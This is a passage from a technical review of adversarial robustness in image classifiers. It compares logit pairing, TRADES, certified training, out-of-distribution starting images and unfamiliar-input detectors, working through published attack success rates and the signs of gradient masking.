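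Adversarial pairing did better than the two variants that need less computation when combined with adversarial training. The next table compares networks with and without the pairing term under the strongest attack. The networks trained on either an even mix of clean and perturbed images or perturbed images only. The perturbed images for Tiny ImageNet came from attacks aimed at the least-likely class.

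| Dataset | Training images | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half perturbed | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All perturbed | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half perturbed | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | All perturbed | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half perturbed | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All perturbed | 16.3% | 16.5% |

Pairing added 2 to 4 percentage points when half of the images were clean, far less than the reported jump from 3.9% to 27.9%. When all of them were perturbed, it made no clear difference on two datasets and lowered accuracy on MNIST. With 1,000 test images, sampling error is around one point, so the smallest differences are not meaningful. Mosbach and colleagues doubt that even the larger gains are all real, because a distorted loss surface could still prevent their strongest attack from finding some adversarial images.

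Adversarial logit pairing worked unusually well on MNIST. A network that learned to classify from clean images only, with pairing as its sole defence, kept 88.9% accuracy against an attack with 10,000 restarts. The same method kept only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet, so testing on MNIST alone would have made it look successful.

The Tiny ImageNet results also test the two criticisms of the training. Replacing the targeted training attacks with untargeted ones raised accuracy from 9.4% to 17.9% without pairing and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it, as Engstrom and colleagues would predict. The evidence on clean images is mixed. Leaving them out raised accuracy from 9.4% to 16.3% when the training attacks were targeted, but lowered it from 17.9% to 12.5% when they were untargeted. That last network was only 19.6% accurate on unmodified images, so it had barely learned the task.

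### Out-of-distribution images against a defence that had already failed

Sehwag and colleagues attacked a network trained with adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, again with a budget of 16. The table gives target success rates for both kinds of target and both losses.

| Source of the starting images | Random target, cross-entropy | Random target, logit loss | Least-likely target, cross-entropy | Least-likely target, logit loss |
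|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (in-distribution) | 99.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| MNIST | 98.8% | 97.0% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| VOC12 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Internet photographs | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5% | 47.7% | 0% | 0% |

The 99.4% for ImageNet's own images is close to the 98.6% that Engstrom and colleagues measured at the same budget. With random targets and cross-entropy, the four other image sources gave between 98.8% and 100%. OOD images had almost no advantage because the defence had already failed against ordinary ones.

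In the hardest setting, with least-likely targets and the logit loss, the attack failed slightly more often on ImageNet images (6.1%) than on four other sources of digits and photographs (0.5% to 3.4%). The network's predictions may have been easier to change on unfamiliar images because it was less confident in them. Its mean confidence before the attack was 0.30 on ImageNet images and between 0.14 and 0.27 on the other four sources. But the cross-entropy attack succeeded on 98.9% of the same ImageNet images, so most of the gap reflects the choice of loss.

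As with feature squeezing, we can't rank the sources because the success rates are near 100%. Using a budget of 2 or 4, or comparing the smallest perturbations that work, might reveal a difference, but Sehwag and colleagues report neither for this network.

### Is the network robust on noise, or did the attack stall?

Gaussian noise is the exception in every column. The attack reached a random target from about half of the noise images and never reached the least-likely target. Taken at face value, these results mean the network resists attacks that start from noise far better than attacks that start from photographs, although its training included no noise images.

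The way the attack was run gives reason to doubt the result. PGD started from the unmodified image, and the experimenters stopped it once the loss levelled off. On a bumpy surface, the loss also levels off when the attack gets stuck, so this rule can end an attack that would have succeeded from another starting point. Mosbach and colleagues found that restarts alone cut measured accuracy from 39.0% to 5.0% on the squeezed MNIST network and from 10.0% to 3.6% on the released Tiny ImageNet network. A drop as large as the one on MNIST would close much of the gap for noise with random targets.

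Step size also matters. Sehwag and colleagues adjusted it for each experiment according to the budget and how well the attack was doing, but a step size that works for photographs may not work for noise. Mosbach and colleagues searched over combinations of step size and step count, and the best step size on MNIST was about 20 times the default.

Some details favour a real effect. Both losses gave nearly the same rates, 48.5% and 47.7%, so a flaw in one loss is an unlikely cause. The network was also more confident on unmodified noise (0.41) than on any other source, so the attack had to change a prediction the network already favoured. When the attack succeeded with cross-entropy, mean confidence was only 0.45, against 0.95 or more for every other source, so even the successes were marginal. However, both losses depend on the same network, so a loss surface that makes one attack fail can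 also make the other fail.

The 0% for least-likely targets may also rest on less evidence than it seems to. A classifier responds similarly to different noise images, so the least-likely class may have been the same for most of them. The thousand attempts would then mostly repeat one test, showing that one class is hard to reach from noise while others can be reached.

Neither interpretation is well established. One way to check is to attack the noise images again with several step sizes and a few hundred random restarts, then raise the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds. If the attack still fails at a very large budget, it has stalled. Until someone runs this check, the 48.5% is only a lower bound on the attack's success rate, not evidence that logit pairing protects a network from noise.

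### TRADES and later methods that penalise disagreement

The idea of penalising differences between clean and perturbed outputs outlived logit pairing. Its most influential successor is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

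The natural error $R_{nat}$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error $R_{bdy}$ is the share that it classifies correctly until an attack pushes them into another class. Their main CIFAR-10 network had 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under attack, so its natural error was 15.08% and its total error under attack was 43.39%. The difference of 28.31% is the boundary error.

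TRADES has one loss term for each part:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\tilde{x}} D_{KL}\big(p(x) \parallel p(\tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image with label $y$. The second is the largest disagreement an attack can find, within the budget, between the class probabilities for the clean and perturbed images. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. In tests on a smaller network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 changed robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. If the second term gets all the weight, a network can minimise the loss by giving every image the same class probabilities.

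TRADES looks a lot like logit pairing, but Zhang and colleagues stress two differences. In logit pairing, the training attack searches for an image that the network misclassifies, and the penalty then compares its logits with the clean ones. In TRADES, the attack maximises the same disagreement that the penalty measures. TRADES also compares probabilities instead of logits. In the three-class example, the disagreement is about 0.18, or 1.09 after multiplying by the usual $\beta$ of 6. If a perturbation added 3 to every logit, the probabilities would not change, so the TRADES penalty would be zero, while the logit pairing term would be 27.

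Zhang and colleagues ran TRADES through the test that logit pairing had failed. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8, its robust accuracy was 56.61% after 20 steps of PGD and 56.43% after 1,000. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training scored 47.04% against 20 steps. An entry based on TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which other teams' attacks had no access to the network's gradients.

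Methods other than adding steps can also expose gradient masking. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. The table shows two of these networks.

| Training run | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack (no gradients) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
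| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Selecting a network by its PGD score would have favoured the unstable one, although it was only about half as robust under AutoAttack. A gradient-free black-box search was also much more effective against it than PGD, which is a standard sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues suggest that the network had overfitted to the training attack, reaching a state in which gradient-based attacks struggle to change its outputs. During some periods of training, it classified perturbed images more accurately than clean ones.

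On CIFAR-100, all ten runs were unstable with $\beta = 1$, seven were with $\beta = 3$, and none were with $\beta = 6$. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable, at $\beta = 1$. Failures were most common when the penalty was weak and the loss on clean images dominated. This fits Engstrom and colleagues' complaint about clean images better than the idea that pairing always masks gradients. Smaller batches and higher learning rates also made failures more likely. Li and colleagues could repair a run by adding Gaussian noise to the images in ten batches whenever a measure of masking rose too high. This brought average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% back to 20.0%.

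Other researchers kept the penalty but changed what it compares. *THAT* (2021) argues that with many classes, the TRADES penalty depends too much on the many classes with tiny probabilities, and compares the network's internal features instead. Kannan and colleagues had suggested pairing features as a next step. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between two perturbed images made from differently cropped or altered versions of the same picture. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that limiting the logits can improve adversarial training, even though logit squeezing on its own mostly masks gradients.

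By 2024, according to Li and colleagues, many newer methods outperformed TRADES, but researchers still built on it and used it as a baseline. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, compares its method with TRADES, among others, using the original $\beta$ of 6 for TRADES.

These robust accuracies for TRADES all come from attacks on test images from the training dataset, so they don't show how well it resists attacks that start from images outside that dataset. In its usual form, the penalty applies only near the training images. A network could give nearly the same scores to a ship from the training set and its perturbed copy, yet completely change its answer when a mushroom from outside the dataset is perturbed.

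The logit-pairing penalty needs no label because it compares two outputs of the same network. Zhang and colleagues note that a defender can therefore compute it on unlabelled images. These would include photographs containing none of the classifier's classes, for which ordinary adversarial training has no correct label to train on. The network would learn to give such a photograph and its perturbed copy the same scores, whatever those scores are, making it harder for an attacker to push the copy into a chosen class.

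## Adversarial training and certified training

Feature squeezing and logit pairing did little to protect ordinary test images once attackers took these defences into account, so an attacker had little to gain by starting from an unfamiliar image. Adversarial training and certified training do make a network harder to fool on test images, and certified training also provides a proof of robustness for many of them. But in the 2019 comparison by Sehwag and colleagues, much of this protection disappeared when the attacker started from photographs or noise. On MNIST, adversarial training lost nearly all of its protection.

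### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $L$ for the loss and $S$ for the allowed perturbations, for example all changes of at most 8 per pixel value. The attacker looks for the perturbation that most raises the loss on image $x$ with label $y$ (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst loss small on average (the outer minimum). In practice, PGD finds an approximate worst perturbation for each image in a batch, and the trainer updates the network on the perturbed batch.

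Adversarial training worked better than any earlier defence. Against the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their best MNIST network kept more than 89% accuracy and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

If the worst loss on an image is small enough, no allowed perturbation can fool the network there. But the training objective averages this loss only over labelled images from $D$, the distribution behind the training data. A photograph of a mushroom has no correct label $y$ among CIFAR-10's classes, so it contributes nothing to a CIFAR-10 network's objective. Training therefore doesn't directly make the network robust around the mushroom, though it may do so indirectly.

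### Certified training with a convex outer polytope

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, in training as well as in testing. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, instead compute a limit on what any perturbation can do. They consider every list of logits that the network can produce from images within the budget around $x$:

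$$Z_\epsilon(x) = \{\, z(x+\Delta) : \lVert \Delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

This set is called the adversarial polytope. It is usually not convex, meaning it has dents, so finding the point that most favours a wrong class is very slow. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a larger convex shape, where a linear program can find the worst point. If the correct class still has the highest score at that point, it has the highest score everywhere in the polytope.

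The dents come from the network's hidden units. Each unit applies the ReLU function, which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Let a unit's input $a$ range from $\ell$ to $u$ as the image varies within the budget. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If it includes zero, Wong and Kolter allow any output $h$ that satisfies

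$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge a, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(a-\ell)}{u-\ell}$$

A network with two input pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two hidden units illustrates how this produces a certificate. The hidden units have inputs $2x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$. Class A's lead over class B is the first unit's output minus twice the second's, minus 0.1. For the image (0.6, 0.5), the outputs are 0.7 and 0.1, so A leads by 0.4.

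With a budget of 0.1, the first unit's input stays between 0.4 and 1.0, so its output is exact. The second unit's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, and the last inequality becomes $h \le 0.75(a + 0.1)$. The linear program then gives a lower bound of 0.20 on A's lead. This is pessimistic, since the true minimum is 0.30, but because the bound is above zero, it proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

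Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class is impractical for real networks because they have too many units. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network gives a looser but still valid bound. Training then minimises a loss based on this bound, summed over the training examples. Like the min-max objective, this sum has no term for images from outside the training distribution.

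The next table gives their results, with budgets on a 0 to 1 scale. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Error without an attack | Error under PGD | Proven limit on error under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

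An ordinarily trained MNIST network had an error of 81.68% under the same PGD attack. However, training the certified MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, and the method could not handle images as large as ImageNet's.

### What a certificate for one image covers

A certificate for image $x$ guarantees that every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$ gets the same class as $x$. An image at a smaller distance $d$ from $x$ therefore has a certificate of radius $\epsilon - d$. The certificate gives no information about images farther than $\epsilon$ from $x$.

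In the two-pixel network, the darker image (0.3, 0.3) also belongs to class A, with a lead of 0.2. Changing it to (0.2, 0.4) stays within the budget of 0.1 but puts class B ahead by 0.1. The proof for (0.6, 0.5) does not rule this out, because the darker image is 0.3 away. Photographs are even farther from digits. A mid-grey pixel differs by about 0.5, five times the MNIST budget, from the black and white pixels that make up most of a digit.

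A tester can nevertheless compute certificates for photographs directly. The method needs no correct labels, because it can use the class that the network predicts. The share of photographs without a certificate would be an upper limit on how often any attack within the budget could succeed, including attacks not yet invented. Sehwag and colleagues report only the results of attacks, which give a lower limit.

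Wong and Kolter also suggest rejecting any submitted image that has no certificate. If an attacker changes an image's predicted class with a perturbation within the budget, the perturbed image cannot have a certificate, because the original image lies within the budget of it and has a different predicted class. This holds whatever the original image shows, so the filter would also reject OOD adversarial inputs.

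But an attacker who starts from noise has no reason to keep to the budget, and could try to push the image deeper into the target class until it passes the filter. The filter would also reject some clean images, possibly as many as 5.82% of MNIST digits and 40.67% of house numbers, based on the proven limits above.

### Success rates from out-of-distribution images

Sehwag and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained networks and two certified ones. The table gives target success rates for PGD with cross-entropy loss and random targets. Each budget is in brackets.

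| Source of the starting images | Adversarially trained, MNIST (0.3) | Adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 (8) | Certified, MNIST (0.1) | Certified, CIFAR-10 (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5% (in-distribution) | 5.1% | 0.6% (in-distribution) | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 22.9% (in-distribution) | 67.2% | 15.1% (in-distribution) |
| ImageNet | 97.2% | 44.9% | 72.1% | 23.4% |
| VOC12 | 99.3% | 54.9% | 68.7% | 26.4% |
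| Internet photographs | 95.4% | 46.3% | 58.4% | 19.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 29.1% |

Attacks on the adversarially trained MNIST network almost always succeeded unless they started from a digit, in which case they almost never did. A better attack on the digits is unlikely to change this result much. Mądry and colleagues measured 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks, so the network misclassified at most 11% of digits, and fewer would be misclassified as a class picked at random. Mosbach and colleagues measured 88.0% accuracy on a similar network after an attack with 10,000 restarts.

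The certified MNIST network provides even firmer evidence. Its 98.2% accuracy matches that of Wong and Kolter's network, for which no attack within a budget of 0.1 can cause more than 5.82% error on the test digits. The figures of 58.4% to 79.0% for other sources include only adversarial inputs that the attack actually found. If the two networks are the same, the gap is therefore at least 52 percentage points, regardless of future attacks on the digits. For the other defences, a stronger attack on in-distribution images could still narrow the gap.

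MNIST may explain part of the collapse. Wong and Kolter remark that turning every pixel black or white is a reasonable defence for digits, and a network trained only on digits may learn to do something similar. Photographs contain many mid-grey pixels, which a perturbation budget of 0.3 can push to either side of a black-white threshold.

Adversarial training gave the CIFAR-10 network less protection here, but it still stopped about half of the attacks from photographs and one in eight from noise, since attacks on an undefended network succeed nearly every time. The gap for photographs is less certain than the MNIST gap. The attacks by Mądry and colleagues left their CIFAR-10 network wrong on 54% of test images when any wrong class counted as a success, so a better targeted attack might raise the 22.9% considerably, and there is no proven limit on the increase. Closing the gap for noise would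 take a much larger improvement.

The network was about equally confident in its answers to successful attacks whether they started from CIFAR-10 images (a mean of 0.81) or from photographs and noise (0.78 to 0.86). Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore not single out the OOD images.

Digits were harder for an attacker to use as starting images than CIFAR-10's own images, so being out of distribution does not by itself make a starting image useful. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from the particular structure of digits.

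### A certified network attacked outside its guarantee

The certified CIFAR-10 network uses the method of *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which extends certified training to larger networks. It was trained with a budget of 2, but Sehwag and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 8. Training with a budget of 8 would have cut its accuracy on unmodified images from 66.2% to 27.1%.

A certificate with a radius of 2 does not cover perturbations between 2 and 8. The 15.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 images therefore does not contradict the certificates, and the 29.1% from noise does not show that they fail on unfamiliar images. An attack with a budget of 2 would test the certified range.

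The small gap between sources is also hard to interpret. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that the attacks did poorly because the network itself is poor. Its mean confidence on unmodified test images was only 0.57. A network with such low confidence may resist attacks partly because it responds weakly to all inputs, and that kind of resistance has little value.

### How far the "4×" figure holds

According to the abstract of the 2019 study, OOD adversarial examples reach up to four times the target success rate of in-distribution ones. This figure comes from the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where the rate is 87.9% for examples made from noise and 22.9% for in-distribution examples, a ratio of 3.8. For examples made from photographs, the ratio on the same network is 2.0 to 2.4. On the certified CIFAR-10 network, the ratio is at most 1.9.

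"Up to" is wrong for MNIST, where the ratio is about 66 for the adversarially trained network and above 130 for the certified one. Sehwag and colleagues mention a ratio of 66.7 in the body of the study. Ratios this large aren't very informative because they depend on a few successes. If the 1.5% comes from 15 successes in 1,000 attempts, chance could easily have produced 10 or 20. The ratio for VOC12 would then be about 100 or 50, but the difference of almost 98 percentage points would hardly change.

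The choice of budget also matters. Sehwag and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with budgets of 1 and 16 as well. Some figures for a budget of 8 differ slightly from those above, presumably because they come from a separate run.

| Source of the starting images | Random target, budget 1 | Random target, budget 8 | Random target, budget 16 | Least-likely target, budget 8 | Least-likely target, budget 16 |
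|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 1.3% | 22.9% | 65.6% | 5.1% | 48.6% |
| MNIST | 1.0% | 5.1% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 3.2% | 44.9% | 83.8% | 4.9% | 53.9% |
| VOC12 | 3.5% | 54.9% | 91.0% | 11.5% | 74.2% |
| Internet photographs | 3.6% | 46.3% | 83.9% | 12.2% | 63.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.0% | 88.6% | 100% | 6.1% | 100% |

With random targets, noise's advantage is 8.5 times at a budget of 1, 3.9 times at 8 and 1.5 times at 16. The ratio must fall as the budget grows because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

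With least-likely targets and a budget of 8, the gap nearly disappears because the attack rarely succeeds from any starting image. It succeeded on 5.1% of CIFAR-10 images and on 0% to 12.2% of images from the other sources. With a budget of 16, OOD images do make these harder targets easier to reach. The success rate was 26 points higher on VOC12 images than on CIFAR-10 images, and 51 points higher on noise.

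The result for noise images rose from 6.1% to 100% when the budget doubled, much more sharply than for any other source. This suggests that the noise images, on which the headline figure depends, all reach the target class at nearly the same distance. If so, they amount to little more than one test repeated, as with logit pairing.

On MNIST, the gap remains even when attacks target the class the network considers least likely. These attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained network on 0% of digits and 92.1% to 100% of images from the other sources. Against the certified network, they succeeded on 0% of digits and 26.8% to 33.6% of photographs, but their success rate on noise fell to 0%.

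In the abstract of their later workshop paper, Sehwag and colleagues still describe OOD adversarial examples as a strong threat to adversarial training but no longer give a factor.

### A partial repeat by the same group

Song and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the 2019 one, come closest to repeating the test. They adversarially trained another CIFAR-10 network of the same design, put it behind a detector of unfamiliar inputs, and attacked it with a budget of 8. One of their detectors, Deep-SVDD, accepts an image if features computed from it fall inside a sphere fitted to the training data. It is the most useful of their detectors for a comparison because it works independently of the classifier and the attack got nearly every image past it.

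| Source of the starting images | No detector (Sehwag and colleagues) | Behind Deep-SVDD (Song and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.1% | 15.3% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 41.5% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 48.6% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 52.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 34.9% |

The results for photographs agree well, so the 2019 figures for them do not depend on one particular network. The results for digits and noise do not agree, so 5.1% and 87.9% are less dependable than the figures for photographs. The rate for digits tripled, although an attack that must also evade a detector should succeed less often. The second network may have been easier to fool from digits, or the second attack may have been better tuned. The rate for noise could have fallen because the detector was hard to evade, since it let through only 18.4% of unmodified noise images.

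Song and colleagues did not attack CIFAR-10 images in this test, so there is no in-distribution rate to compare with the others. Later work has mostly studied detection. *HALO* (2025) and *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) both report that adversarial training for classification does not make a network reliably distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs under attack.

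### Robust accuracy on shifted test images

There is much more evidence on a milder kind of unfamiliar image, which still belongs to one of the network's classes, such as a cat in fog for a CIFAR-10 network. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 robust networks on such images. It used newly collected versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, artistic renditions of the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and added noise. The budget was 8 for the main CIFAR-10 tests and 4 for ImageNet.

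Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. The table shows four CIFAR-10 networks, with results on shifted images averaged over all shifts.

| Network | Clean accuracy, original images | Clean accuracy, shifted images | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM (the most robust on original images) | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% |
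| HAT | 88.1% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 31.6% |
| FBF | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% |

Some of this loss occurs because the networks make more mistakes on shifted images even without an attack. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly removes that part. Of the original images that the BDM network classifies correctly, about 76% are still classified correctly under attack, compared with 58% of the shifted ones. For TRADES, the figures are 62% and 48%. The defence itself is therefore weaker on shifted images, even though the classes are the same.

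Li and colleagues found that networks with higher robust accuracy on original images lose more percentage points under a shift, which they describe as diminishing returns. In relative terms, the four networks in the table each keep a similar share of their robust accuracy, between 58% and 63%. Progress on ordinary test images has partly carried over to shifted ones.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on shifted images rises in a nearly straight line with robust accuracy on original images. Extending the line to a network with perfect robustness on original images gives an estimated ceiling of 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. This is a long extrapolation, because the best CIFAR-10 network in the table reaches only 70.7%. Some shifts do not follow this trend. HAT lost 46 points on test images with added Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9 points.

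Training for unusual images did not by itself protect against adversarial attacks. CARD-Deck, which leads a ranking for corrupted images, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted images without an attack but only 0.5% under attack.

These results can't substitute for the missing results on attacks that start from OOD images. Li and colleagues note that the 2019 study examined classes the network had never seen, while theirs keeps the classes and changes only the images. Robust accuracy can't be measured on an image from an unseen class, such as a mushroom, because none of the network's labels is correct. The only similarity between the two kinds of result is that protection usually weakens away from the training data.

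### Robust vision-language models

Recent work on transferring robustness has centred on CLIP, a model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so a user can change the list of classes without retraining. Ordinary CLIP has almost no resistance to attack, so researchers adversarially train its image encoder on one dataset and then test it against attacks on other datasets.

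Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, state the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim \mathcal{T}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_T} \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The formula adds to the one from Mądry and colleagues an outer average over classification tasks $T$ that the defender does not know in advance, each with its own classes and images. In practice, the defender still trains on a single dataset and hopes that the robustness transfers. Zhang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on 15 others, where their method beat earlier ones by at least 3.85 percentage points on average.

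Other studies follow the same design. *AGFT* (2026) trains on ImageNet and tests on 14 further datasets. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and attacks the model on other datasets with budgets of 2 and 4. At a budget of 1, the models in *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) averaged 35.61% to 38.39% robust accuracy over several datasets and attacks. Because these budgets are so small, the figures are hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8.

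Robustness transfers to other datasets, but very unevenly. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports that under AutoAttack, an established method called TeCoA had a robust accuracy of 39.07% on ImageNet and between 4.95% and 82.11% on 14 other datasets, while undefended CLIP averaged 2.69%. A model can score higher on an unfamiliar dataset than on ImageNet, mainly because it is easier to distinguish ten classes than 1,000.

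It is fairer to compare datasets with the same number of classes, such as STL10, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten each. TeCoA's robust accuracy was 82.11% on STL10, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, 58.21% on the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10 and 15.67% on the satellite images of EuroSAT. We would expect this order if protection weakens as images differ more from the training images, but clean accuracy probably falls in the same order and would account for part of the decline.

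In all these tests, the list of classes matches the dataset, so every image's correct class is on the list. To recreate the 2019 attack setting, a tester would give a robust CLIP model the ten CIFAR-10 class names, start attacks from images of mushrooms, digits and noise, and count how often the model assigns the attacker's chosen class. No published study appears to have done this, or to have repeated the 2019 comparison on recent CIFAR-10 networks such as BDM. The available success rates for attacks from OOD images were therefore measured on adversarially trained networks from 2019 and 2020, and nobody appears to have measured whether the large gains in robust accuracy since then have narrowed the gap.

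## Detectors and classifiers trained to reject unfamiliar inputs

A CIFAR-10 classifier has to give an image of a mushroom one of its ten labels, even though none of them fits, however robustly it was trained. The most direct remedy is to let the system reject such images. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar an image is and rejects it if the score is beyond a threshold. MagNet uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score, but most detectors compute theirs from the classifier itself.

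### How detectors score unfamiliarity

The simplest detector rejects images on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The defender usually sets this threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass.

ODIN, a widely used detector from 2017, refines this in two ways. Like some of MagNet's detectors, it divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax:

$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

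At the usual temperature of 1,000, the score depends on how far the top logit lies above the average of all the logits. Suppose that image A has one logit of 10 and nine of 0, while image B has logits of 20 and 13 and eight of 0. Ordinary confidence is slightly higher for A (0.9996) than for B (0.9991) because B has a closer runner-up. With a temperature of 1,000, B scores higher (0.1017) than A (0.1009) because its top logit is further above the average.

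ODIN also nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, by 0.0014 on a 0 to 1 scale for CIFAR-10, and then scores the nudged image. This tends to raise the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones.

The Mahalanobis detector uses features, the numbers that a hidden layer of the classifier computes from an image. It records the average features $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary within a class. The distance of an image with features $f(x)$ from the nearest class is

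$$d(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^T \, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the class average by 2 in only the first feature has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, while one that differs by 2 in only the second has a distance of 16. The full detector combines the distances from several layers, with weights fitted on a sample of familiar and unfamiliar images.

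Other methods retrain the classifier. Outlier Exposure and Network Agnostophobia add unrelated pictures to the training data and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for those pictures.

### Why a confident attack passes a confidence threshold

An attacker who lowers the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_T$, raises the probability $p_T$ that the classifier assigns to the target class. Once the target is the most probable class, $p_T$ is the classifier's confidence. If a detector rejects images below a confidence of 0.9, any attack that brings the loss under 0.105 makes the classifier predict the target class and also passes the detector, even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists.

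Sehwag and colleagues tested whether attacked OOD images could pass two detectors protecting CIFAR-10 networks. One was ODIN, and the other was a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, which learns to assign equal probability to every class for synthetic images generated near the boundaries of the training data. They used 100 steps of ordinary PGD towards random target classes, with no separate loss term for the detector. The table shows the share of attacked OOD images that passed.

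| Source of the starting images | ODIN, budget 8 | ODIN, budget 16 | Confidence-calibrated, budget 8 | Confidence-calibrated, budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.6% | 99.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet | 68.8% | 97.4% | 46.4% | 47.5% |
| VOC12 | 74.4% | 97.4% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Internet photographs | 81.6% | 98.7% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0% | 4.2% | 20.9% | 21.9% |

ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every source when they were not attacked. When an attack with a budget of 8 was applied, it missed between 68.8% and 81.6% of the attacked photographs and digits.

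The temperature may explain why ODIN still caught some of them. Cross-entropy is almost zero for an image like A, so the attack can barely reduce it further, but A's score could still be below ODIN's threshold. An attack that targeted ODIN's score directly would keep raising it.

The confidence-calibrated classifier looks much stronger, with at most 47.5% of attacked images passing, but this figure is a lower bound that a better attack might raise considerably. Doubling the distortion budget barely changed the result, and even an attack with unlimited distortion did not get every image through. Such an attack could have turned any starting image into a CIFAR-10 photograph, and 95% of those pass, so it must have missed images that would have passed. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of failure as a sign of gradient masking, and Sehwag and colleagues also suspect that the network's gradients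 were uninformative.

ODIN's success on noise depended on the network. With a DenseNet, 0% of the attacked noise images passed, but when Sehwag and colleagues used a wide residual network, close to 100% did.

### Attacking the detector and the classifier together

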